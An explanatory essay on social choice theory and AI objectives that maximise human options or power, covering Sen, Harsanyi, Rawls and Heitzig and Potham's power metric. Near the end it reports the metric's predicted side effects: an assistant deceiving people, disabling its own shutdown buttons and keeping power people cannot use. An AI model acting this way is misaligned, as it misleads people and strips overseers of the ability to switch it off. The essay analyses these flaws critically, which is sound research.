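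Sen's example is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prudish man would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a second man enjoy it. The second man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man's preference settles whether he or nobody reads it, the overall ranking puts "nobody" above "the prude" and "the second man" above "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the second man", so the ranking is circular.

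The proof also works when the two private decisions have nothing in common. Suppose Ana decides between w and x and Ben decides between y and z, with these rankings, best first:

- Ana: z, w, x, y
- Ben: x, y, z, w

The resulting ranking is circular. Ana's control puts w above x, Ana and Ben both prefer x to y, Ben's control puts y above z, and both prefer z to w.

Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that rights can conflict even without the Pareto condition. Suppose Ana and Ben can each paint their own bedroom white or yellow. Ana wants the rooms to match and Ben wants them to differ. Whatever the colours are, one of them would rather repaint and has the right to, so their choices cycle through all four combinations. Gibbard made rights consistent with the Pareto condition by letting people waive a right when using it would lead to an outcome they like less. Mapping Ignorance describes a later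 result by the philosopher Hun Chung, who found that the conflict between rights and the Pareto condition can persist even when people conceptualise the same events differently.

Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that Sen was wrong to treat rights as a way of ranking outcomes. In Nozick's account, people settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society then ranks the possibilities that remain. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed a related view in 1992, in which having a right means having certain actions available, whatever outcome follows. d'Aspremont and Gevers agreed that games specifying each person's available actions are better suited to studying rights than rules for combining scores. On this view, Ana has her right as long as she may paint her own bedroom, and there is no contradiction even if she and Ben waste paint by repeatedly repainting.

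Empowerment fits this view of rights quite well, because it gives people control without ranking outcomes by their preferences. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore avoids Sen's contradiction, but it can still leave everyone with an outcome they all like less than another it could have brought about.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a loud speaker. Each gains 1 unit of enjoyment from playing music and loses 2 when the other plays. Each is better off playing whatever the other does, so both play and end up at −1. If neither played, both would be at 0. With the speakers, each controls whether their own music is on, which gives them 1 bit of control. Without the speakers, each has none. The assistant therefore keeps the speakers working, although Ana and Ben would both be happier without them.

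Ana and Ben could agree to keep quiet, and the assistant could help by offering to switch off both speakers if they both ask. But silence is already possible, so the offer adds no new outcome, and an objective that counts outcomes gives the assistant no reason to make the offer. Following a unanimous preference is not always right, either. In the book example, many people would let each man decide what he reads, even though both men prefer a different outcome. To tell the two cases apart, the assistant would need to know what people want and why.

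### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support adding up scores. Suppose each person ranks lotteries, which are choices with uncertain results, by their expected score (the probability-weighted average), and the overall ranking does the same with its own score. Suppose also that two lotteries tie overall whenever every person is indifferent between them. Then the overall score must be a weighted sum of the individual scores, plus a constant.

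The second assumption means the overall score depends only on the individual scores. Each person's score for a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their scores for those outcomes, and the overall score must average in the same way. A function that preserves averages is linear, so the overall score is a weighted sum of the individual scores.

The theorem does not determine the weights. A person's preferences among lotteries determine their scores only up to a choice of zero and unit, so we can multiply all of Ana's scores by ten and divide her weight by ten without changing the overall ranking. A weight of 100 for Ana and 1 for Ben satisfies every assumption. The bargaining weights in the tea and coffee drinkers' example are undetermined in the same way. Harsanyi thought that people stripped of their personal characteristics would share one basic preference, which could provide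 a common scale. D'Aspremont and Gevers called this a "Holy Grail" and left readers to judge whether it would produce agreement.

The theorem applies to options if the assistant judges uncertain plans by expected bits and is indifferent between two plans whenever each person's expected bits are the same in both. The assistant must then rank plans by a weighted sum of people's bits, so it can't put the worst-off person first or multiply scores. Peter Diamond objected to this kind of rule in 1967. Suppose the assistant could toss a coin between plan 1 and its mirror image, in which Ben has 16 rooms and Ana has one. With equal weights, the coin toss and plan 1 both score 4 bits, so the assistant has no reason to toss the coin. But the toss gives Ben a chance of the larger share, which many people would consider fairer.

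A related method, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, for models of a particular mathematical form, that one fixed setting of an AI model can have the same expected effect on people as this random pick. In the house example, random dictatorship would mean a coin toss between plan 1, which gives Ana the most rooms, and plan 3, which gives Ben the most.

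| | Ana's expected rooms | Ben's expected rooms | Ana's expected bits | Ben's expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between plans 1 and 3 | 9.5 | 2 | 2.79 | 0.79 |
| Plan 2 | 9 | 2 | 3.17 | 1.00 |

Random dictatorship needs no comparison between people, but whether it is better than plan 2 depends on how the designer measures options. The coin toss is better for Ana and no worse for Ben if the designer counts rooms, but it is worse for both if the designer counts bits.

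### Ranking plans by equality

A designer could avoid totals and choose the plan that distributes options most equally. Laurence Kranich's *Equitable opportunities* (1996) studies the simplest version for two people, in which a distribution is more equitable if the difference between the sizes of their option sets is smaller. In the house, the differences under plans 1, 2 and 3 are 15, 7 and 0 rooms, so plan 3 is the most equitable. But locking Ana and Ben into one room each would score as well as plan 3, and better than giving Ana ten rooms and Ben nine.

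In *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality*, Ok and Kranich (1995) tried to adapt a standard principle from the study of income. Taking money from a richer person and giving it to a poorer one reduces inequality, provided it doesn't reverse their positions. Their equalising step for options gives the person with fewer options one that the other person already has, and takes nothing away. In the house, the assistant could let Ben into one of Ana's rooms while she keeps her access.

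Ok and Kranich proved that, when sets are ranked by size, one distribution is more equal than another in this sense exactly when a series of such steps can turn the second into the first. This is also equivalent to every welfare measure that penalises inequality in this sense ranking the first higher. The ranking covers only distributions that draw on the same overall list of options. It cannot rank any of the three plans for the house against another, because every move towards equality takes rooms from Ana.

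Ok and Kranich's ranking also differs from Kranich's rule. Suppose Ana can use the kitchen and the study, and Ben can use the study and the garden. Letting both use all three makes their options more alike, so equality increases under Ok and Kranich's ranking. But Ana and Ben have the same number of options as each other both before and after the change, so Kranich's rule treats the two arrangements as equally equitable.

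Giving quality even a small role can make the method fail. Suppose everyone considers the kitchen the best room, and we rank sets by size and then, for sets of equal size, by the best room in them. Ana has only the kitchen, while Ben has the study and the garden. Giving Ana either of Ben's rooms would make her set better than his. This reverses their positions, so no equalising step is possible, and the method cannot reach the fully equal arrangement in which both can use all three rooms. Ok and Kranich found this "very troubling". *On opportunity inequality measurement* (Ok, 1997) concludes that any such measure depends on how we rank individual option sets, and that the approach works only for a restricted choice of ranking.

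### Whether theorems about welfare apply to options

These theorems also apply to an objective that ignores welfare and preferences, because the proofs of Arrow's theorem and the results on comparability use only rankings or numbers, whatever those represent. d'Aspremont and Gevers wrote that the numbers could summarise people's life expectancy or their opportunities. An assistant that gives each person a score in bits and combines those scores therefore faces the same limits as one that combines measures of happiness.

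A better version of the objection concerns Arrow's first condition. Preferences can take almost any form, but the number of rooms Ana can reach is fixed by the layout of the house. The philosopher Susan Hurley made a similar point about using Arrow's theorem to weigh moral values. She argued that the ranking a moral value gives to the same alternatives, unlike a person's ranking, cannot change from one occasion to another. This objection is good when a designer writes an objective for one known house, but weaker for an assistant meant for many homes, because their layouts can produce any combination of rankings, including the circle for Ana, Ben and Cleo.

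Arrow's theorem also has versions for a single set of rankings. They replace the fifth condition with a requirement that two pairs of plans be treated the same way if they produce the same pattern of winners and losers. A designer can reject this requirement if other facts about the plans matter, such as how much each person gains or whose bedroom is at stake.

The results on comparability also leave out such facts. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, traces the reason to work by Sen, d'Aspremont and Gevers in the 1970s. If a rule works for every set of scores, compares plans two at a time and treats plans with identical scores as equal, then only the scores can affect its ranking. Suppose two plans each leave Ben three rooms, but only one includes his own bedroom. A rule of this kind must treat them equally. A penalty for each room that someone loses can treat them differently,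 so it can fall outside these theorems, but it also protects Ana's larger share.

An objective that ignores preferences avoids the contradiction in Sen's theorem because it cannot meet his version of the Pareto condition. Harsanyi's theorem applies only to an assistant that ranks uncertain plans by their expected scores, and a designer who cares about fair chances could reject that way of ranking them.

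Most current work on social choice and AI starts from preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that common training methods compress people's judgements into a single score for the model's behaviour. Adding up bits also produces a single score, but it doesn't require anyone to report what they want, so people can't get a better result by lying about their preferences, as they can in voting. They can still have an incentive to mislead the assistant, because effective empowerment depends on how they behave. For example, someone who doesn't care where they go could get more help by varying their routine.

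## A power measure built to be fair between people

A designer who is willing to compare one person's bits with another's must still decide how much priority to give whoever has fewer. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham made that decision and many others explicit. They built a score for a whole population in stages, and at each stage they listed the conditions they wanted and proved which formulas satisfy them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses similar formulas with fewer proofs.

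### The chance of attaining a goal

A goal, in this work, is a set of states in which someone's wish is satisfied, such as every state where Ana is in the kitchen. The designer gives each person a list of possible goals. For each goal in turn, the assistant calculates how well the person would do if they had it. The result is the person's capability C for goal g in state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g

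C(s, g) = γ × expected value of C(s′, g) if it does not

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1. If the world reaches a final state without satisfying the goal, C is 0. The expected value assumes that the person pursues g and the assistant follows its own policy. If Ana has a 90 percent chance of reaching the kitchen in exactly ten steps and γ is 0.99, her capability for that goal is about 0.81.

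The calculation averages other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have. This partly accounts for competition, such as two people wanting the last free meeting room. But if each person has a hundred possible goals, the calculation treats a clash over the room as rare, even at nine on a Monday morning, when everyone wants it.

Six conditions restrict the formula for C. For example, C must depend only on how likely each course of events is, and it must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal. These conditions leave two functions undetermined, so Heitzig and Potham used the simplest ones that work and called this a "pragmatic choice".

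### From capabilities to individual power

The second formula combines a person's capabilities into their individual power I, in bits:

I(s) = log₂ [ sum over every possible goal g of C(s, g)^ζ ]

If Ana is certain to attain any of k possible goals, and discounting is negligible, she has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ must be above 1, so unreliable options count for less. With ζ = 2, two certain outcomes give 1 bit, while four outcomes with a 50 percent chance each give 0. The woman whose lock sticks half the time is already inside and has a 50 percent chance of getting out, so she has log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits.

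Her score is the same whether or not she ever wants to leave. This avoids one unfairness of effective empowerment, which gives people with regular habits a lower score.

Seven conditions lead to this formula. The names of the goals must not matter, and greater capability for any goal must raise the score. If a person is equally capable of achieving a goal in two states, that goal must not affect how the states compare. Adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise the score. Delaying everything equally must not change which state ranks higher. If a person's life divides into two parts that don't affect each other, the total in bits must be the sum of the bits from each part.

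Heitzig and Potham proved that these conditions determine the measure except for its unit and the value of ζ. They suggested ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can choose among k outcomes then has log₂ k bits of power, and someone for whom chance picks among them has −log₂ k bits.

The condition that favours reliability is a value judgement, and it means the measure is not fully neutral among goals. With ζ = 2, raising someone's chance of achieving an easy goal from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.17 to the sum inside the logarithm, while raising their chance of achieving a hard one from 10 to 20 percent adds only 0.03. An assistant therefore has much less reason to help someone whose goals are hard to achieve.

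The coverage requirement and the delay condition also conflict as written. Coverage requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, so everyone always has a capability of 1 for something. The delay condition applies only when a delay reduces all of a person's capabilities, which would leave none at 1, so it never applies. The proof still works under a weaker version of coverage, in which everyone always has some chance of attaining at least one goal. The 2025 paper had a requirement of this kind, which allows scores to fall below zero.

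Some requirement like this is necessary because if one person could attain no goal under any plan, the formula for the whole group would give every plan the same score of minus infinity, and the assistant would have no reason to help anyone.

### Combining people

The third formula combines everyone's individual power into present aggregate power P:

P(s) = −log₂ [ sum over every person h of 2^(−ξ × I_h(s)) ]

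I_h is the individual power of person h, and ξ is a positive number that sets how much priority people with little power receive. Someone who can attain k goals for certain adds 1/k^ξ to the sum. With ξ = 1, someone with only one option adds 1, someone with two adds 1/2 and someone with a thousand adds 1/1,000. Each person's term therefore measures their lack of power, and the minus sign means that a smaller sum gives a higher score.

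Heitzig and Potham wanted P to meet these conditions:

- **Individualism and anonymity.** Only people's individual power matters, and swapping names changes nothing.
- **Continuity and monotonicity.** P changes smoothly and rises whenever anyone gains power.
- **Independence.** Someone who has the same power in two states does not affect how those states compare.
- **Disempowerment focus.** Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing.
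- **Delay invariance.** Delaying everyone's goals equally does not change which state ranks higher.
- **Inequality aversion.** Moving some bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, provided it doesn't reverse their positions.
- **Limited trade-off.** There is some loss to one person that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for.
- **Additivity for one person.** If only one person exists, independent parts of their life add up.

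They proved that these conditions determine the formula, except for the unit and the value of ξ. The proof needs either inequality aversion or limited trade-off, but not both.

The derivation doesn't strictly need to assume inequality aversion or limited trade-off, because the disempowerment focus implies both. That condition requires an all-powerful person to leave P unchanged, so a person's contribution to P must approach a ceiling as their power grows, which rules out a sum of bits. Of the formulas that satisfy delay invariance, only the one above has such a ceiling, and it is averse to inequality for every ξ. The main moral choice is therefore to give the most powerful people almost no weight. A designer who rejected the disempowerment focus, inequality aversion and limited trade-off could add up everyone's bits instead.

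The formula covers much of the range that the comparability theorems leave open. As ξ approaches 0, it ranks plans by total bits, and as ξ grows, it comes closer to ranking them by the worst-off person alone. The table shows its results for the plans for Ana and Ben's house, treating each room as a goal that a person can attain immediately and with certainty.

| | Sum with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 2 |
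|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 (Ana 16, Ben 1) | 1/16 + 1 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Plan 2 (Ana 9, Ben 2) | 1/9 + 1/2 | 0.71 | 1.93 |
| Plan 3 (Ana 3, Ben 3) | 1/3 + 1/3 | 0.58 | 2.17 |

The assistant chooses plan 2 when ξ = 1 and plan 3 when ξ = 2, switching at about 1.44. It never chooses plan 1, however small ξ is. Under plan 2, a small gain in bits for Ben counts 4.5 times as much as the same gain for Ana if ξ is 1, and about 20 times as much if ξ is 2.

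In 2025, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 and gave a rough guide to its effect. If the assistant takes one option from someone who has k of them, where k is large, it can make up for this by giving two more options to another person who has k, or five more to someone who has 2k. The 2026 version leaves ξ open, so two designers who accept every condition can still disagree about whether Ben gets a third room.

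### Protecting a person's last choice

The 2025 paper chose ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last choice from being traded for one other person's gain. Heitzig and Potham later proved a more general version. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each, so each adds 2^(−ξ) to the sum, which is

(k + 1) × 2^(−ξ)

Now the assistant takes away one person's bit and gives the other k people as much power as it likes. The person with no choice left adds 1, and each of the others still adds something, however small. The new sum is therefore above 1. If the old sum was at most 1, the change must lower P. That is the case whenever

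k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

| Value of ξ | Number of others whose gains can never outweigh one person's last bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion |

A designer would need to set ξ to about 33 to keep one person's last bit of power from being outweighed by gains to everyone else alive. The assistant would then focus almost entirely on whoever had the least power, even when it could do little for them.

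At ξ = 1, the protection no longer holds once there are three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo can each reach two rooms, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. If the assistant confines Ben to one room and gives Ana and Cleo five each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4. The lower sum means a higher score, even though Ben no longer has a choice of rooms.

The corollary also assumes that the others already have a bit each. Suppose instead that Ben has two rooms and Cleo has one. An assistant that takes a room from Ben and gives Cleo two more raises the score whatever ξ is, because the formula scores the result as if Ben had gained a third room and Cleo had kept her one. This follows from anonymity, since the formula ignores who had the choice before. The objective therefore avoids the bias towards existing arrangements that a penalty on losses creates, but it gives Ben no claim to keep what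 he has.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledged that this much inequality aversion might seem extreme, but defended it by appealing to minimal individual rights. A right normally holds however many people would benefit from breaking it, whereas their measure protects a person's last bit of power only up to a number of beneficiaries that the designer chooses.

### Time, chance and the assistant's choice

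An assistant's actions have later effects too, so two further stages combine P over time and over uncertain futures. The conditions allow three kinds of formula at each stage: a plain average or discounted total, one that gives extra weight to the best moments or outcomes, and one that gives extra weight to the worst. Heitzig and Potham chose the third kind for both stages because they wanted the assistant to smooth out people's power over time and to reduce uncertainty. Two more parameters, η for time and ρ for uncertainty, set how strongly it does so. Setting ρ to 1 lets the assistant calculate the score one step at a time.

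| Stage | What the proofs settle | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for one goal | The general form, with two functions open | The simplest functions, and the discount γ |
| One person's power | A logarithm of summed powers | ζ above 1, with 2 suggested |
| Everyone's power now | The formula for P | ξ above 0 |
| Power over time | Three kinds of formula | Extra weight on bad moments, η and a discount |
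| Power under uncertainty | Three kinds of formula | Extra weight on bad outcomes, and ρ |

The order of the stages also affects people. The assistant combines everyone's power at each moment before it combines the moments, and it never calculates each person's lifetime total, so it cannot distinguish a permanent inequality from a temporary one. If Ana has nine rooms and Ben two, P is the same tomorrow whether they keep those shares or swap them.

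An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the opposite order, which first gives each person a lifetime score. Suppose ξ is 2, η and ρ are 1, and discounting over two evenings is negligible. If Ana has nine rooms on both evenings and Ben has two, the overall score is −0.07. If they swap on the second evening, it is 0.42. Heitzig and Potham kept the original order for what they called pragmatic reasons. One is that the original order gives the assistant a reward at every moment, which makes training easier.

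Lifetime scores can also be unfair to people with fewer years left. The appendix suggests that a person's discount could reflect their life expectancy, so a shorter expectancy would mean a stronger discount. In that formula, a stronger discount shrinks the total of what a person lacks. An older person would therefore seem better off than a younger person with the same options, and would get less priority.

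Heitzig and Potham's assistant has a reason to toss a coin between plan 1 and its mirror image, because its measure of a person's capability includes chances that are still open. An assistant that ranks plans by expected total bits has no such reason. Suppose the one room that the loser gets is among the winner's 16. Before the coin lands, Ana and Ben are each certain of one room and have a 50 percent chance of reaching each of the other 15. With ζ = 2, each has log₂ 4.75, or 2.25 bits, and with ξ = 1 the aggregate is 1.25. Once the coin lands, the aggregate drops to −0.09, the same as for plan 1 without a toss.

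Heitzig and Potham had the assistant choose plans at random, with higher-scoring plans more likely, because any measure of power will miss something and an assistant that always maximised the score would exploit the error. A parameter β sets how strongly the odds favour higher-scoring plans. With ξ = 1 and β = 5, the value they used in 2025, an assistant choosing by the scores in the house table would pick plan 2 about 58 percent of the time, plan 3 about 38 percent and plan 1 about 4 percent, so Ben's second room would depend partly on chance.

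### What the designer still has to supply

The conditions govern what happens to scores once the designer has described each person. They do not check whether the descriptions are fair.

Each description includes a list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham noted that some goals may appear on it in many more variations than others, and that some may be much broader. The board of useless switches shows how serious this problem could be. Under this measure, extra detail about a person can also make them look powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and the designer splits each of Ana's rooms into two goals, such as reaching the desk side and the window side. Her shares under plans 2 and 3 become 18 and 6 goals. Plan 2 then scores 0.85 and plan 3 scores 1.00, so the assistant switches to the plan that is worse for Ana. Adding up bits would not have this effect, because Ana would gain one bit under every plan.

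Heitzig and Potham suggested treating every state of the world as a possible goal, so that no one has to list the goals separately. But whoever decides how finely the assistant's model describes the world still chooses which goals are possible.

Goals can also concern other people. If Ana's list includes both "Ben is in the garden" and "Ben is in his room", being able to lock him in adds to her power. The lock also reduces Ben's power, so it will often lower the aggregate, but the formula counts power over another person the same way it counts power over a lamp. Heitzig and Potham left people's ability to affect one another's power for future research.

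They also mentioned scoring groups on goals that their members can attain only together. This would give people credit for things they control jointly, which a sum of individual scores can miss. But an office of 20 people contains 1,048,575 possible groups, and anyone who belonged to many powerful groups would count many times.

The designer's model of how people behave matters just as much. It has to cover each person's habits, their mistakes and what they expect from others. If the designer wrongly assumes that Ben can open a heavy door, Ben's score is too high and he gets less help.

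People who make more mistakes also get smaller menus. Suppose a person's reliability is β_h, so that the odds of choosing the right option over any particular wrong one are e^(β_h) to 1. Heitzig and Potham proved that the assistant will tend to offer about

(e^(β_h) − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options. With ζ = 2, that means about 19 options for someone with a reliability of 3, and about 6 for someone with a reliability of 2. This may be kind to a person whom long menus overwhelm. But if the assistant has underestimated someone, perhaps because they speak an unfamiliar language, it withholds options that they could have used. The low estimate also makes them seem less powerful, which gives them more priority elsewhere. The formula treats two people with the same parameters equally, so its fairness depends on how the designer estimated them.

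### Who counts as a person

The sum includes every human. Heitzig and Potham acknowledged that disputes over who counts as human, and over population ethics, would probably arise in very large settings. The sum excludes animals, which Cannell's proposal to empower all agency would include. The formula's behaviour also depends on when each person enters and leaves the sum.

If n people each have I bits, the formula simplifies to

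P = ξ × I − log₂ n

Each doubling of the population therefore lowers P by one bit, even if the new people have as many options as everyone else. This follows from the disempowerment focus, which means that anyone with less than unlimited power lowers P by joining the population. A designer who adopts that condition to keep powerful people from dominating also adopts a preference for smaller populations.

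Two examples set in the house use ξ = 1. In one, Ben dies under plan 2 and Ana keeps her nine rooms. In the other, a child is born under plan 3 and can soon reach the same three rooms as the adults.

| | P if the list includes only living people | P if the person is on the list throughout, with 0 bits when not alive |
|---|---|---|
| Ben dies | Rises from 0.71 to 3.17 | Falls from 0.71 to −0.15 |
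| A child is born | Falls from 0.58 to 0 | Rises from −0.74 to 0 |

A list that includes only living people would reward the assistant for Ben's death. Heitzig and Potham's mathematics avoids this by using a fixed set of people. But a fixed set protects people who do not exist yet only if it includes them, and including them gives the assistant a reason to make sure they are born. The designer also has to decide which of countless possible people to include, even though the assistant's actions will affect who is born.

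The same problem occurs on a smaller scale whenever people can leave. If an assistant for the house counts only the people inside, it could raise P from 0.71 to 3.17 by getting Ben to move out.

Even when the list of people is settled, future people count for less. One of the conditions on time requires earlier power to be better than later power, and Heitzig and Potham proved that this forces a discount factor below 1. At 0.99 per year, what people lack a century from now counts 37 percent as much as what people lack today. Anonymity applies only to people at the same moment, so the objective can be neutral among contemporaries and still favour earlier generations over later ones.

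### What the assistant would probably do

Heitzig and Potham worked out what the objective would lead an assistant to do in several simple situations. If the assistant can divide money or another resource between two people, it will usually split it equally. It does so when each extra unit adds no more bits of power than the one before, and in some cases where it adds more. When returns rise steeply enough, the split becomes unequal. In one example from the 2025 paper, a share m of the resource gives a person m² bits, and the assistant gives everything to one person. In another, a share m gives m² + 0.1 log m bits, and the assistant gives one person about 14 percent and the other the rest.

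These examples assume that both people benefit equally from the resource. Suppose instead that each of ten units gives Ana one bit but gives Ben only half a bit, because he has a disability that makes everything more expensive. With ξ = 1, the assistant gives Ana four units and Ben six, which gives her 4 bits and him 3. An assistant that maximized the total number of bits would give all ten units to Ana. The aggregate corrects much of Ben's disadvantage but leaves some of it, because each unit gives him fewer bits than it would give Ana.

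The assistant may also deceive people when accurate beliefs would lead them to a worse result. In one example from the 2025 supplement, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 75 percent chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, that person has a one in three chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a one in six chance. With accurate beliefs, one person cooperates and the other does not. But if the assistant convinces each person that the other will not cooperate, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the deception raises P from −3.32 to −1.83.

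This leaves the person who would have succeeded for certain worse off, and both people lose an accurate picture of each other. Heitzig and Potham suggested penalizing the gap between what people believe about one another and what the assistant predicts. The designer would also have to choose the size of the penalty.

A third prediction is about whether the assistant lets a person switch it off. Heitzig and Potham let the assistant disable either of two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button gives the person an extra choice, but pressing the destroy button ends the assistant's help permanently. In most cases, the assistant therefore enables only the pause button.

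In a numerical example from 2025, the person has 100 options with the assistant's help, and the assistant expects them to press each button 1 percent of the time. It never enables the destroy button if its help has any value. If the chance of destruction falls to 0.1 percent, the assistant enables that button only if the person would keep at least about 92 options without its help. It disables even the pause button if the person would have almost no options left.

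This puts people who want the system gone at a disadvantage. Destroying it can be one of their many goals, but the score falls if they achieve it and lose the assistant's help with the rest. The more likely someone is to use the button, the less likely the assistant is to provide it. The example has only one person, but in a group the assistant would also count what everyone else would lose.

The measure treats other permanent choices similarly. In another example, a person with 100 options might want a pill that causes an irreversible coma. With a discount of 0.99, the assistant hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at each step is below about one in a million. Most people would welcome that caution. But the calculation does not depend on whether the choice is bad, so someone who had carefully decided to give up most of their options permanently would face the same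 resistance.

The assistant might also end up with more power than the people it serves. In the 2025 supplement, it opens boxes of switches. Fewer than half of the switches have labels that people can read. The assistant hands over the readable ones and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that people can't use would only delay opening the next box.

Heitzig and Potham wrote that it was unclear whether effects like these are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase aggregate human power. This defence depends on accepting their measure of power, so it does little to persuade someone who wants to destroy the assistant because they think it measures the wrong thing.

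### Tests so far

The 2025 paper tested the objective in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door stood between the person and a goal square. The robot did not know which square was the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. The parameters were ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the score can lead to useful help without information about the person's actual goal. Because there was only one person, the experiment did not test how the objective aggregates power across people, and the robot had no opportunity to favor one person over another.

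In later work, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, studied the score for one person, or individual power. They proved that individual power guarantees a minimum level of goal revelation (how much events reveal about the person's goal), but that high goal revelation does not guarantee any individual power. Individual power also distinguishes a working interface from their rewired one, while goal revelation and empowerment do not. With ζ = 2, the person's individual power is 0.70 bits with the working interface and minus infinity with the rewired one, because the rewiring leaves the person unable to attain either goal.

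In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' 1,000 random environments, the state with the highest individual power also had the highest goal revelation 41.8 percent of the time. They did not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself, and their results cover only one person.

A seminar announcement for Heitzig (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put "guaranteed" in quotation marks when describing the promise that an assistant fully maximising the measure would not disempower humanity. The promise holds only under the assistant's model of the world and the chosen definition of power. The 2026 paper calls for independent attempts to break the whole approach and for tests with real people in large settings. Testing the measure's fairness would require at least two people whose options conflict, and varying their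 lists of goals and the assistant's estimates of their reliability as well as ξ.

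## Liberal neutrality and all-purpose goods

A designer who lists the goals people might have will tend to favour people whose goals are on the list. Liberal political philosophers face a similar problem when they ask how the state should treat citizens who disagree about what makes a life worth living. Many of them think the state should be neutral among these views, which they call "conceptions of the good". But the state still has to distribute something, and almost anything it distributes will suit some lives better than others.

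John Rawls's answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was to distribute things that are useful for almost any life. He called these primary goods and listed rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it, what religion they would have or what they would care about. They would know only that they had some plan for their lives and needed the means to carry it out. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would then allow inequalities in the other primary goods only if those inequalities benefited the people who had least.

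Much like these choosers, a goal-agnostic assistant doesn't know what anyone wants, so it tries to increase something useful for many purposes. But Rawls did not let anyone trade a basic liberty for more money. An assistant that adds up bits would accept such a trade, because it counts a bit gained from a choice of sandwiches as much as a bit gained from a choice of religions.

### Lives that primary goods serve badly

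In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that primary goods are not equally useful for every conception of the good. They help with many individual plans, but less with a life that is possible only in a certain kind of society, such as one whose members all work towards a shared ideal. Nagel thought Rawls had built into the choice of principles a liberal view of life that treats "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path" as the best anyone could wish for a person (quoted in Patten).

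Suppose a village choir can sing only when all twelve of its singers come. At first there is nothing else to do on Tuesday evenings, so everyone comes. Then each singer gets a car and can spend the evening in town instead. Each now has two options instead of one, a gain of one bit. If each singer still comes nine times in ten, independently of the others, all twelve are there only 28 percent of the time. The people who cared most about the choir have lost most of its evenings, even though everyone has gained an option.

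Adina Schwartz, also writing in 1973, focused on people who want little. Her example was a socialist who believes that a good life depends on fulfilling work and that more than a modest amount of wealth would harm him. If such people exist, Rawls's choosers cannot assume that they themselves would want more of every primary good. *Behind the veil of ignorance* argues that this undermines the whole agreement, because everyone could accept it only if primary goods were neutral among the preferences people turn out to have.

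Rawls had partly anticipated Schwartz. He wrote in 1971 that nobody has to accept more primary goods than they want, and that nobody suffers from having a greater liberty. A monk, for example, can give his income away. But the choir's singers can't protect their Tuesdays by refusing a car, because their loss comes from how the others use their cars.

In "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), Rawls replied that a just society doesn't have to make every way of life equally easy. People who share an ideal can use their liberties to live together by its rules, as long as members are free to leave. He also came to justify primary goods as what citizens need to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, rather than as things every rational person happens to want. On this justification, he doesn't have to show that Schwartz's socialist wants money. But it also makes the list openly less neutral,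 since the ability to revise one's beliefs matters less to someone who hopes never to revise them.

In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), Rawls returned to the charge of bias towards individualism and distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state has a neutral aim if it does not set out to favour one conception of the good or give more help to those who hold it. It has a neutral effect if its policies do not make people more likely to adopt one conception than another, or if it compensates for any such influence. Rawls accepted neutrality of aim, at least among conceptions that respect other people's liberties, but thought neutrality of effect was impossible. For example, a school that teaches children their legal rights makes it harder for a sect that rejects the modern world to keep its young people. Rawls thought this could be a loss without being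 an injustice, because no society has room for every way of life.

This is a good answer to a sect that could survive only by keeping its members ignorant, but a weaker one to the choir, which never forced anyone to sing. A state that builds a road to the village has other reasons, such as getting people to hospital. If an assistant gives every singer a car only because this adds twelve bits, the only justification is the value of having more options, which the singers dispute.

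### People who want fewer options

Having more liberty can also harm someone directly. For example, some gamblers ask casinos to refuse them entry and would be worse off if the casinos let them in.

Suppose Ben is trying to eat less sugar and has given Ana the only key to the cake cupboard. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a formula for the value of a menu A to someone in his position:

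V(A) = [ highest u(x) + v(x) for any x in A ] − [ highest v(y) for any y in A ]

Here u(x) is how good option x is in Ben's considered judgement, and v(x) is how tempting it is. Suppose fruit has a u of 3 and a v of 0, while cake has 1 for each.

| What Ben can eat | Value to Ben | His options in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit only | 3 | 0 |
| Fruit or cake | 2 | 1 |
| Cake only | 1 | 0 |

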